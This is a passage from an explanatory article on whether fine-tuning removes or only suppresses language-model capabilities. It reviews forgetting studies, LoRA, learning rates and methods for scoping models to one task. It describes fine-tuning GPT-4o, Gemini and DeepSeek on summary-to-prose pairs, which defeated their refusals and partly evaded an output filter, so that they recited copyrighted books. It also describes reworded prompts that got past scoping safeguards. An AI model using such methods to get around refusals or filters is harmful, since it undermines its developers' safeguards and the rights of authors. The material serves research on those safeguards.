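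The score can be negative because the fine-tuned model has to undo its preference against the deleted rules before it can use them again. That preference grew throughout fine-tuning, and relearning slowed while the representations were still intact. The bottom-level rules took longer to relearn than to learn at every point, since a new network learns them in very few steps. Low savings can therefore come from strong suppression of an easy skill as well as from erasure, which is a reason to use a probe alongside a recovery test. Luo and colleagues ran this experiment on only one model.

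Prompting did not bring the rules back. The researchers gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a string from the original grammar, which included deleted rules. The model completed the string almost entirely with kept rules, even at a stage when retraining would have recovered the deleted ones quickly. Jain and colleagues had recovered a hidden counting skill by using another name for the task, so prompts can recover some skills but not others that are equally intact.

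### From two languages to one

In a test on ordinary language, Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with 34 million weights on documents in which each sentence was randomly either English or French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone for 100,000 steps.

The model stopped writing French well before step 100. To test whether it could still process French, the researchers compared its activations for normal sentences with its activations for shuffled versions of the same sentences. If the two no longer differ, the model is no longer sensitive to the language's structure. The difference began to disappear only after step 100, and French context also stopped helping the model predict English sentences.

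The control in the recovery test was a model of the same design trained only on English. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, the bilingual model recovered its French almost immediately when it was trained on bilingual text again. After 1,000 steps or more, recovery took almost as long as the English-only model needed to learn French for the first time. By the definition used so far, French was close to removed. Switching the two languages, or replacing French with Turkish, produced similar results.

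A thousand steps is a short training run, about 33 million tokens compared with 3.3 billion in pretraining. The loss of French after so little training considerably weakens the hope, based on Jain and colleagues' longer runs, that skills will survive short commercial fine-tuning. However, the model was tiny, half of its pretraining text was in French, and the researchers ran each fine-tuning only once.

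They found a delay between the change in output and the change in representations only in some cases when they tested models that people actually use. They fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's family of programming models, for 30,000 steps on Python files converted to a single style of indentation or string formatting. These formatting preferences are also a poor stand-in for a body of knowledge.

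Luo and colleagues note that all their main experiments narrow the training data without adding anything, and that they did not study reinforcement learning. The dental claims leave out chemistry but also add billing codes for the model to learn. When the researchers replaced the rules at one level of the grammar with new ones, the models forgot and relearned in a more complicated way, which the researchers did not fully analyse.

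### How much larger models lose

For larger models, published losses range from almost none to severe. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning cut scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) reports that training a Qwen model with seven billion weights on medical questions raised its medical score from 0.353 to 0.448 but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.918 to 0.364. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 0.687 to 0.614. Other methods of training the same model reached a similar medical score and kept the GSM8K score between 0.74 and 0.83, but they lowered the MMLU score further, to between 0.52 and 0.57. Even for one model and one medical task, the measured loss depends on both the training method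 and the test.

Averages can also hide losses, because a model may lose some answers and gain others. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model gained 191 answers on a medical exam and lost 264 that it had previously got right. The net change of 73 conceals the loss of nearly half of what it had known. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. They subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses, which for questions with *k* options is

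chance losses = (1 − *a*₁)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*₂)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the accuracy before and after. For a model that falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, lucky guesses account for losses on 2% of all the questions.

Harmon and colleagues applied this to almost 30 combinations of model and training, mostly using models that other developers had already released. Continued pretraining, which means training on a very large body of text from one field, caused low to moderate forgetting when it was used to turn general models into coding or mathematics models. Mathematics models forgot significantly more than coding models, and larger models forgot somewhat less than smaller ones. These losses are much smaller than the collapses in some laboratory experiments, perhaps because developers who intend to release a model check for such damage and adjust the training.

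Harmon and colleagues also examined the models' wrong answers. When asked in an ordinary chat format who was president of the United States, a coding model might reply and then add code, often with the answer embedded in it. Other models gave a number when the test required a letter. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The researchers warn that their measure may count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it and the test failed to draw it out. The coding model's case is similar to the dental model's but milder, and at least part of its apparent forgetting is suppression.

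### Learning rate in real domain training

Experiments on large models broadly confirm that the learning rate matters. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about 10,000 medical calculations, such as working out a stroke-risk score from a patient note, and on 49,000 shopping searches. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the models usually did about as well on the new task as at higher rates and lost much less of their ability to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems and write code. Many of the earlier studies that reported severe losses used rates 5 to 20 times higher.

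They also derive a limit on the damage. If fine-tuning improves the model's fit to the new data by a fixed amount Δ, then under their assumptions the loss on general text is at most

*k*₁Δ + *k*₂Δ²λ

where λ is here the size of each step, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term, as they would in Luo and colleagues' account, but leave the first unchanged. That fits the finding that small rates did not always eliminate the loss. The formula is only an upper limit, however, and the actual loss may be much lower.

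Lin and colleagues found that models trained to output only a label tolerated a higher learning rate than models trained to write out their reasoning first. They suggest this is because a bare label contains few tokens that the model finds improbable, and improbable tokens cause the largest changes to the weights. For the dental product, training on billing codes alone may therefore do less damage to the model's other knowledge than training on a dentist's written explanations, even though it makes the output look far more specialised.

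Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of a billion weights each on dialogues at different learning rates. They compared checkpoints with the same training loss, which had therefore learned the new data equally well. The models trained at higher rates scored lower on six general tests, and their internal activations had moved further from the original model's. Doubling the rate roughly doubled this movement at each step but less than doubled the improvement in loss, so reaching a given loss at a higher rate required more internal change.

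Much of that internal change came early in training, whereas in the artificial-grammar experiment the representations hardly changed until long after the output had. The two findings are compatible if activations can change a good deal without losing information, but they suggest that the separation between quick changes in behaviour and slow loss of knowledge may be less clear in larger models.

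A counterexample comes from *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), in which a Qwen model with 14 billion weights was trained on examples of worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but to 40.5% at the lower rate of 10⁻⁵. The model trained at the lower rate had also learned less of the new task, so it may have been at an earlier and more disrupted stage of training. A second pass brought it closer to the other model on the new task and restored some of its other scores, but its instruction-following score rose only to 41.6%.

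A model can also fit the new data better without gaining knowledge. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a model trained on Cantonese text at increasing rates fitted that text better and better, while its general scores fell and its scores on questions about culture barely changed. A vendor that reports only how well its model fits the company's own documents therefore hasn't shown what the model lost.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

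Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, and some newer comparisons agree. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on several tasks in turn. Full fine-tuning lowered its scores on earlier tasks by an average of 19.9 points, compared with 0.6 for LoRA. But LoRA learned less, and its final accuracy across all the tasks was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other parameter-efficient methods, and LoRA forgot least in nine of 12 settings.

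LoRA may forget less largely because it learns less. In the medical exam experiment, LoRA learned 193 new answers and lost 286, while full fine-tuning learned 191 and lost 264. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces Biderman and colleagues' result when each method uses only the learning rate at which it learns best, but finds that across a range of rates, some version of full fine-tuning always learns more and forgets less than LoRA.

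The medical calculations allow a comparison at one low learning rate, 10⁻⁶. The scores below are averages over three models, each with three or four billion weights.

| Method | Medical score | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.534 | 0.692 |
| Full fine-tuning with a penalty for large weight changes | 0.506 | 0.697 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 0.490 |
| Averaging the fine-tuned and original weights | 0.198 | 0.727 |

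The penalty resembles the pull towards the original weights that preserved the deleted grammar rules. Here it added almost nothing, perhaps because the weights drift so little at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Averaging protected general skills mainly by undoing the medical training. LoRA barely learned the task, so the learning rate was probably too low for it. Its poor general score comes mostly from one model, Google's Gemma3-4B, which scored 0.124 with LoRA and 0.673 without.

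### Longer training and reinforcement learning

Continued pretraining can run to billions of tokens, which gives random movements of the weights more time to accumulate. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, followed eight Qwen models through up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. At each checkpoint they merged the trained weights with the original ones to preserve the models' ability to follow instructions. An AI judge's preference for the models' answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, but accuracy on medical exam questions took 3.5 billion. Style again changed faster than knowledge, although with so few models the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This result is about gaining new knowledge rather than losing old knowledge.

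Such merging does not always work. Harmon and colleagues merged a coding model and two reasoning models with their starting models and found no reliable reduction in forgetting.

A more dependable remedy is to keep old material in the training data, a method called replay. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), very small English models learned Spanish. Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning reduced how much English they forgot, but each further cut helped less. With replay, the models could learn Spanish at a high learning rate and avoid most of the forgetting it otherwise causes. A company that mixes general text into its domain data will therefore probably preserve more of the model's other abilities, including any the company would rather remove.

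Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that this causes less forgetting than training the model on answers it did not produce, because it changes the model's behaviour less for the same gain. The paper measures the change on the new task by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the fine-tuned model's answer probabilities are from the original model's. The larger this divergence, the more the model forgot. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the benefit to training on the model's own current answers. Training only on the original model's answers caused severe forgetting, while regenerating them with the updated model during training caused little or none.

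The difference between reinforcement learning and training on written solutions is less clear among finished models. Harmon and colleagues found similar patterns of forgetting after both. One mathematics model trained with reinforcement learning did badly across many subjects, mainly because it did not follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

### Where a specialised product might fall

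These measurements don't show how close a particular product is to erasure, but the bilingual model allows a rough estimate. It had nearly lost its French after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵. If the inverse-square rule held for that model, the same loss would take 36,000 steps at 10⁻⁵ but only 360 at 10⁻⁴. If the insurer trained on 10,000 claims three times in batches of 32, training would take about 940 steps. That is less than 3% of the steps needed for the same loss at the lower rate, but more than twice the number needed at the higher rate.

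The calculation mainly shows how much the result depends on one setting. Luo and colleagues checked the inverse-square rule only on the artificial grammar. Batch size also affects how noisy each training step is, and a model with billions of weights may be able to learn dental codes without disturbing its knowledge of chemistry. Knowledge that appears throughout pretraining may also be harder to erase than what a tiny model learned from half its training text.

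To place a real product on this scale, a tester would need its learning rate, number of steps, batch size and weight decay, along with the starting model and access to the activations. The studies of larger models mostly report only test scores.

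## Commercial models that recited books after fine-tuning on plot summaries

A recovery test requires less access to a model than a probe does. It can be run through the online fine-tuning services that several AI companies sell, which don't show customers a model's weights or activations. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) ran recovery tests this way on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. They also fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model whose Chinese developer publishes its weights.

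All three models refuse to recite long passages of copyrighted books when a user asks directly. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned them on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models recited passages from *The Hunger Games*, *Coraline* and many other books, none of which were in the fine-tuning data. This is strong evidence that earlier training had suppressed the text without removing it. It is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning revives other capabilities, because the fine-tuning task, turning a plot summary into a novelist's exact prose, is itself close to recitation.

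### From plot summary to prose

Liu and colleagues cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o then summarised each excerpt in about half as many words, keeping the characters' names and the order of the sentences. In each fine-tuning example, the request contained the summary and asked for an excerpt of a certain length in the style of a named author, and the answer was the original excerpt. Commercial writing assistants also expand outlines into prose, so a customer could have an ordinary reason to fine-tune a model this way.

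The test covered 81 books by 47 contemporary authors. For 15 of the authors, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on an author's other books and tested them on one they had left out. For the other 32, they fine-tuned the models only on Murakami's books. For each excerpt in a test book, each model received a summary and wrote 100 versions of the excerpt.

The training was fairly light. Liu and colleagues used the default settings for GPT-4o and Gemini. They trained DeepSeek using LoRA with rank 32 and batches of 16 examples. At that batch size, one pass through the 5,736 Murakami excerpts takes about 360 steps.

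### How the coverage score works

The main score is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in unbroken runs of at least five:

coverage = words inside at least one matching run / all words in the book

Suppose a book consists of this 20-word sentence: *The ferry left at noon and the old man stayed on the quay counting gulls until the light went out.* In its first attempt, the model writes *The ferry left at noon, but his brother stayed on the quay.* The first five words match the book and count toward coverage. The last four also match, but that run is too short to count. In its second attempt, the model writes *She sat there counting gulls until the light went out*, which adds a matching run of seven words. Together, the attempts cover 12 of the 20 words, so coverage is 60%.

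A summary sometimes repeats a phrase from the book, and a model can copy that phrase from the prompt without recalling the book. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude any run of five or more matching words that also appears in the prompt. If the summary in the example had contained "the ferry left at noon", only the other seven words would count, and coverage would fall to 35%.

The score adds up matches from all 100 attempts at every excerpt, and it counts a match from anywhere in the book, so 90% coverage doesn't mean the model wrote out 90% of the book in one go. A person who didn't own the book would also have trouble writing such detailed summaries, or telling which parts of the 100 versions came from the book.

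### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36% across the 81 books, and its longest verbatim passage was 26 words. To limit costs, Liu and colleagues did not run the other two models on every book, but they found the same behaviour in a preliminary check. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5% on books by other authors. The table gives a range of results from this part of the experiment.

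| Book | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Gemini after | DeepSeek after | Longest passage, GPT-4o after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 75.9% | 63.3% | 394 words |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 67.0% | 57.2% | 467 words |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 50.6% | 425 words |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 41.0% | 38.4% | 17 words |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 29.0% | 26.1% | 15 words |
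| *Portnoy's Complaint* | 4.0% | 20.1% | 26.3% | 22.5% | 20 words |

The paper's headline claim that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book describes the extreme cases. Of the 153 book-model pairs in this part of the experiment, only three scored above 80%: GPT-4o on *Coraline* and *Twilight*, and Gemini on *Sapiens*.

Models fine-tuned on an author's own books averaged 35.2% coverage on that author's remaining books, less than the Murakami models scored on books by other authors. The likely reason is that the books by other authors included more bestsellers, and coverage rose with a book's popularity, measured by its number of Goodreads ratings (a rank correlation of 0.70). A popular book probably appears more often in pretraining data, in full or in quotation, which gives a model more chances to memorise it.

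The choice of author for the fine-tuning made little difference. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, and the coverage scores almost matched those of the Murakami models (correlation of 0.98).

### Evidence that the text was already there

Training on Murakami cannot teach a model 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*, so memorised text is unusually well suited to a recovery test. The control model in the counting experiments eventually learned the missing skill, but a control model trained on Murakami would never learn the text of another author's novel. The training it would need is in effect unlimited, so savings are 1 for any passage that the fine-tuned model recited.

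The unmodified GPT-4o received the same summaries and produced almost no long matches, which suggests that the fine-tuned models were not just guessing the original text from detailed summaries. Liu and colleagues also used four measures of how much each summary had in common with its excerpt, and compared them with the length of the longest passage the model recited. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, none of the four correlations exceeded 0.09.

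The models also recited passages that the prompt didn't describe. Of the distinct matches longer than 20 words, 39.9% of GPT-4o's, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's appeared in response to a summary of a different excerpt. Summaries of 23 different excerpts from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* produced the same passage. These stray passages tended to resemble the prompt in meaning. 42.5% of them were in the tenth of the book most similar to the summary, compared with 9.7% of randomly chosen excerpts. Liu and colleagues infer that models store text in a network of associations, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. However, the stray passages make it very implausible that the models were guessing the text from the summary.

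To test whether practice at the task was enough by itself, Liu and colleagues replaced Murakami with two other sources. One was Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the models' pretraining data. The other was 5,736 stories written by a language model and attributed to an invented author. They tested both versions on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Woolf recovered about as much of the book as training on Murakami. Training on the machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long passages.

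Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect occurs only if the fine-tuning data overlaps with the pretraining data. That is plausible, but the machine-written stories differed from Woolf's novels in style as well as being new to the models. A model trained on them may have learned to write like another language model, which would reduce its matches with Margaret Atwood's prose regardless of how much of it the model remembered. Fine-tuning on human-written stories that the models had never seen would test which explanation is right. The comparison also used only one test book.

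The most direct evidence comes from Llama-3.1-405B, a 2024 Meta model with 405 billion weights. Meta published it both before and after instruction training, the stage that turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant that follows requests. Liu and colleagues could therefore measure the same books at three points:

- **After pretraining**, coverage reached 92.0% for the most memorised book, with an unbroken stretch of up to 2,680 words.
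- **After instruction training**, coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%.
- **After fine-tuning on Murakami**, it rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

Two French novels followed the same pattern, although all the fine-tuning text was in English.

Llama's scores include a measurement of the ability to recite books before anything suppressed it, which the experiments on GPT-4o and Gemini lack. Whole pages of novels survived Llama's instruction training, whereas the small bilingual model had almost lost its French. Llama has about 12,000 times as many weights as that model. Fine-tuning didn't recover all of the text, and the scores alone don't show whether instruction training had erased the rest or fine-tuning had failed to bring it back.

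The effect resembles the one that Hinton and Plaut described, in which retraining a network on some forgotten associations helped restore the others. Murakami's and Woolf's novels may correspond to the retrained associations, and the other authors' books to the ones that were restored without retraining.

### Short phrases and chance matches

Five-word phrases such as "she looked at him and" occur in many novels, so some coverage will come from chance. Liu and colleagues estimated this chance coverage by scoring 30 of the test books against text that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

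That is higher than the 7.36% for unmodified GPT-4o on the right books, so part of the rise after fine-tuning does not come from memory. The fine-tuned models' prose is plainer and more novel-like than GPT-4o's usual ornate prose, so it probably shares more stock phrases with real novels. The average of 48.5% is still far above 11.1%, but GPT-4o's 20.1% on *Portnoy's Complaint* is only about two standard deviations above it.

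Even 11.1% may underestimate the overlap expected by chance, because text about the right characters and events will share more phrases with a book than text about a different plot. The ideal control would be a novel published after the models' training data ended, since a model could get the plot from a summary but could not have memorised the prose. All 81 test books came out before then.

Most of the coverage consists of short runs. In the experiment with other authors' books, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Since average coverage was 48.5%, about 11% of a typical book appeared in runs of at least ten words and less than 3% in runs of at least 50. *The Love Hypothesis* reached 43% coverage with no passage longer than 17 words. Some short runs may be imperfect recall, since one wrong word splits a long match in two, but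 the score doesn't separate these from coincidental matches.

GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, which chance cannot explain. The figure was 43.6% for *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. The evidence for hidden memory is therefore very strong for a few famous books but fairly weak for the least-covered ones, and the average includes both.

### Why dental claims might not have the same effect

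Fine-tuning rewarded the models for producing published prose word for word. A model that had memorised Murakami's text could fit the training examples partly by recalling it, and this recall would then carry over to other memorised books. This would resemble the shortcut in the counting experiment, and would also explain why the machine-written stories, which the models had not memorised, had so little effect.

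Training on dental claims does not reward this. The claims are also private records that a general model is unlikely to have seen in pretraining, so they are more like the machine-written stories than Woolf's writing. Dental training would therefore probably not make the insurer's product recite novels, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it would restore the product's knowledge of chemistry. Researchers have separately studied whether unrelated training can revive hazardous knowledge in models trained to lose it.

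Recalling exact text also differs from a skill such as balancing equations. A model can't recite a page unless it has stored the wording, but it can sometimes work out a chemistry answer from related information. The recovered books were also probably among the texts repeated most often in pretraining. Less popular books had lower scores, which suggests that knowledge that appeared only a few times may be easier to lose.

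The result matters to the insurer in one respect, because a customer allowed to fine-tune the product could choose data to recover a particular ability. The customer would need examples resembling the lost task, but not examples of the specific material they wanted back.

### Prompts and filters

Fine-tuning is not always necessary to make a model recite a book. The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro by giving it the opening sentence and asking it to continue. They counted only blocks of at least 100 words, a much stricter standard than runs of five words. GPT-4.1, a close relative of GPT-4o, stopped after the first chapter and yielded 4.0%. The low scores before fine-tuning therefore reflect how the models respond to plot summaries,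 and at least one of the models would have recited a book if prompted differently.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, found the same kind of stored text in downloadable models that had not been trained as chatbots. Some of these models had memorised entire books, but the amount varied enormously between models and between books. Cooper and colleagues stress that any such figure depends on how it is measured. The same is true of the coverage scores above.

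Google has a second defence, separate from the model: a filter that checks Gemini's output and returns an empty response when it detects a passage from a known work. The filter was still active after fine-tuning, which probably lowered some of Gemini's scores. On *The Hunger Games*, Gemini's longest passage was 76 words, compared with 467 for GPT-4o, but Gemini's coverage still reached 67.0%. The filter seems to have been better at stopping long passages than short ones. Such a filter works only while the company runs the model itself, and anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights can run them without one.

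All three models are from 2024 and 2025, and the experiment cannot show how newer models would behave. Their developers may have removed duplicate books from the data or improved the filters. Repeating the work is also expensive, because Liu and colleagues did not release their datasets or fine-tuned weights, and 100 versions of every excerpt from three models means generating more than seven million texts.

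### Whether a model contains a copy

Liu and colleagues designed the experiment with copyright lawsuits in mind. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, and Google made a similar claim. According to IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies*, OpenAI has also argued in court that its safety measures prevent verbatim recitation. The results contradict the claim about stored copies, at least for the most heavily memorised books, if "copy" includes text that someone can extract from the weights. They also show that the safety measures prevent verbatim recitation only while nobody fine-tunes the model in this way.

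Whether a model legally contains a copy of a work may depend on how much effort it takes to extract the work, much as the difference between a suppressed and a removed capability depends on the effort needed to recover it. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy only if extracting it is straightforward. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the litigation against OpenAI, Sag (2026) argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by a model's outputs under realistic conditions.

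A court applying those tests could see the experiment either way. Liu and colleagues used a service OpenAI sells and a task that writing assistants already perform, and needed only a few thousand training examples. But they owned the books, summarised them page by page and collected matches from 100 attempts at every excerpt, which few ordinary users would do.

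## Models trained to answer only within one task

The insurer's model answers a chemistry question with a billing code because the dental claims it was trained on include no examples of a model declining a request. The insurer could add such examples to the training data, or instruct the model to decline anything except dental billing. Training or instructing a model to answer only requests within its assigned task is called scoping.

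A scoped model might answer the question about zinc and hydrochloric acid with "I cannot answer that". This refusal is weak evidence that the model has lost its knowledge of chemistry, just as answering with the code for a porcelain crown would be. The better scoping methods stop most ordinary off-topic requests by limiting the model's outputs or screening its inputs, but the studies that compare them do not test whether the underlying capability remains. There also seems to be no published test of whether scoping still works after someone else fine-tunes the model.

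### Instructions in the system prompt

The easiest way to restrict a model to one task is a system prompt, text the company places before every user's request. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested this on 20 downloadable models in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 specialised assistants, each listing the assistant's role, what it may answer and what it must decline. They then asked 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions unrelated to the assistant's job. For a harder version, another model rewrote each question to look like part of the job while keeping its content.

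Llama-3.3 with 70 billion weights declined 69.7% of the plain questions in English but 4.2% of the disguised ones. The rate fell from 99.3% to 28.7% for the largest Qwen-3 model and from 94.2% to 18.2% for Gemma-3 with 27 billion weights. On average, these three models failed to decline 12% of the plain questions and 83% of the disguised ones. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 70.72%, but that number matches the difference between the two rates. A Mistral model declined the largest share of disguised questions, 76.4%, but it also declined more than a quarter of the legitimate requests.

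These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But a system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps all its general capabilities. In a post on scoping, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues add that a system prompt cannot guarantee that users will keep to the intended task.

### Five methods on the same models

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared this kind of instruction with several kinds of training. They usually started from 2,048 prompts the model should accept and 2,048 it should reject. They took the prompts from a public collection of language tasks and grouped them into categories such as judging the sentiment of a review, summarising an article, or working out what a described function returns. They used three models with seven or eight billion weights, from Mistral, IBM and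 Meta.

The aim was for the model to decline the rejected tasks and keep answering the accepted ones at least as well as before. Yunis and colleagues also tested each model on categories in neither set, because no company can list everything users might ask.

The baseline was a system prompt that told the model to answer only requests about the accepted tasks and to reply "I cannot answer that" to all others. The other methods kept this prompt and added something to it.

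Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reply to accepted requests with the correct answer from the dataset, and to every rejected request with "I cannot answer that".

Yunis and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. It trains the model on two possible replies to each request, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The preferred reply was the real answer for accepted requests and the refusal for rejected ones.

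The probe left the language model unchanged. It used the activations from every layer only to accept or reject requests, so it did not test what knowledge the model retained.

Circuit breakers, a method that other researchers had designed to stop dangerous replies, train the model's activations instead of its wording. The training minimises a weighted sum of two quantities:

accepted requests: ‖*h*′(*x*) − *h*(*x*)‖²

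rejected requests: max(0, cos(*h*′(*x*), *h*(*x*)))

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations that the original model computes for a request *x* at chosen layers, and *h*′(*x*) is the list after training. The first quantity keeps the activations for accepted tasks unchanged. The cosine in the second is 1 when the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the activations for rejected tasks away from their original direction. The model can then no longer reply sensibly to requests for those tasks.

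A model with circuit breakers often doesn't refuse in the usual way. When Yunis and colleagues asked one for a letter to its younger self, it kept repeating the words "words" and "TV". They counted a reply as a rejection if it was repetitive like this or had a word such as "cannot" or "sorry" in its first 30 characters. For the probe, they counted the classifier's decision. None of these measures shows whether the model could have done the task.

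### Requests of a kind absent from training

In one experiment, Yunis and colleagues trained the Mistral model to answer six categories of language task and reject school mathematics and program execution. In another, they swapped the two sets. Neither experiment's training covered question answering or general requests such as writing a recipe. The table gives the share of requests that each method rejected.

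| Method | Language tasks allowed: unseen requests rejected | Language tasks allowed: valid requests rejected | Mathematics and programs allowed: unseen requests rejected | Mathematics and programs allowed: valid requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 42% | 10% | 28% | 16% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28% | 1% | 52% | 0% |
| Preference training | 54% | 1% | 78% | 1% |
| Circuit breakers | 79% | 10% | 96% | 16% |
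| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 54% | 7% | 64% | 26% |
| Probe | 91% | 19% | 93% | 4% |

Models trained with supervised fine-tuning almost never rejected a valid request, and they rejected 95% and 99% of new requests of the kinds they had learned to reject. But when the language tasks were allowed, the fine-tuned model rejected only 28% of unseen kinds of request, fewer than a model given only the system prompt. This is probably because its training examples of rejected requests were all mathematics or programs. The model could fit them by refusing anything that looked like mathematics, without learning to refuse everything outside its task. Jain and colleagues' counting models learned a similar shortcut when the training data allowed it.

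Circuit breakers and the probe did much better on unseen requests, though the averages cover only two categories and vary considerably. Circuit breakers rejected exactly as many valid requests as the system prompt did, probably because they preserve the model's activations for accepted tasks, and with them its tendency to refuse some of those tasks. They also barely changed the performance score on accepted tasks, whereas supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.25 to 0.46 for the language tasks and from 0.15 to 0.26 for mathematics and programs.

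Yunis and colleagues drew a fixed number of rejected examples from more and more categories. With few categories, circuit breakers rejected unseen requests better than supervised fine-tuning did, but as categories were added, supervised fine-tuning improved greatly and circuit breakers tended to get worse. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, since most of the methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. An insurer that wanted its dental model to refuse chemistry questions would do better to train it to reject a few poems, recipes, legal questions and programming problems than thousands of chemistry questions.

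The researchers also trained models to summarise news but no other kind of text. Most methods worked if the examples to be rejected in training included summaries of other text. Without those examples, supervised fine-tuning had trouble separating news from other text, but circuit breakers and the probe often still succeeded.

However, circuit breakers are hard to use well. Their results fluctuated with small changes in the number of training steps, and the best layers to target differed between models. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend supervised fine-tuning or a probe for most purposes, and circuit breakers when varied examples are scarce.

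Another method, activation steering, adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that in 41 of 48 settings, steering made models that handle both images and text refuse more off-topic questions than fine-tuning did. Lei and colleagues had found that steering helped little with their text models, so the result may depend on the model or on how developers choose the pattern.

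Yunis and colleagues also tried several ways of rewording requests to get around the scoping. The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning resisted these attempts poorly. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, although the probe also tended to reject valid requests, and no method came close to stopping every attempt. Circuit breakers may have worked better than supervised fine-tuning because they changed activations throughout the request, which leaves fewer places for a reworded request to avoid the change. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training changed activations mainly near the end.

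### A limit that holds for every prompt

These results apply only to the prompts that the researchers tried, and somebody may find a better one next week. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, therefore looked for a limit that holds whatever the user types. They call a system *M* certified at level ε if

*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ ε for every prompt *x* and every forbidden reply *y*

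where *M*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the system gives exactly the reply *y* to the prompt *x*.

Their method, VALID, combines two models. The general model *L* writes the replies. A much smaller guide model *G*, trained from scratch only on text from the permitted field, estimates how probable each reply is as a piece of text in that field. *G* never receives the user's prompt. VALID releases a reply of *N* tokens only if

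log₂ [*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)] ≤ *kN*

where *k* is a threshold that the company sets. If the reply fails this check, *L* writes another, up to *T* times, after which the system declines to answer.

The limit follows almost directly from the check. Any reply that passes must satisfy *L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*). The chance that *L* writes this reply in any one attempt is *L*(*y* | *x*), so the chance that the system releases it in that attempt is no more than the right-hand side. Over *T* attempts, the chance is at most *T* times as large:

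*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *T* · 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*)

A reply that fails the check has probability zero, so it also satisfies the limit. The limit does not depend on the prompt *x*, so no wording of the request can push a reply's probability above it.

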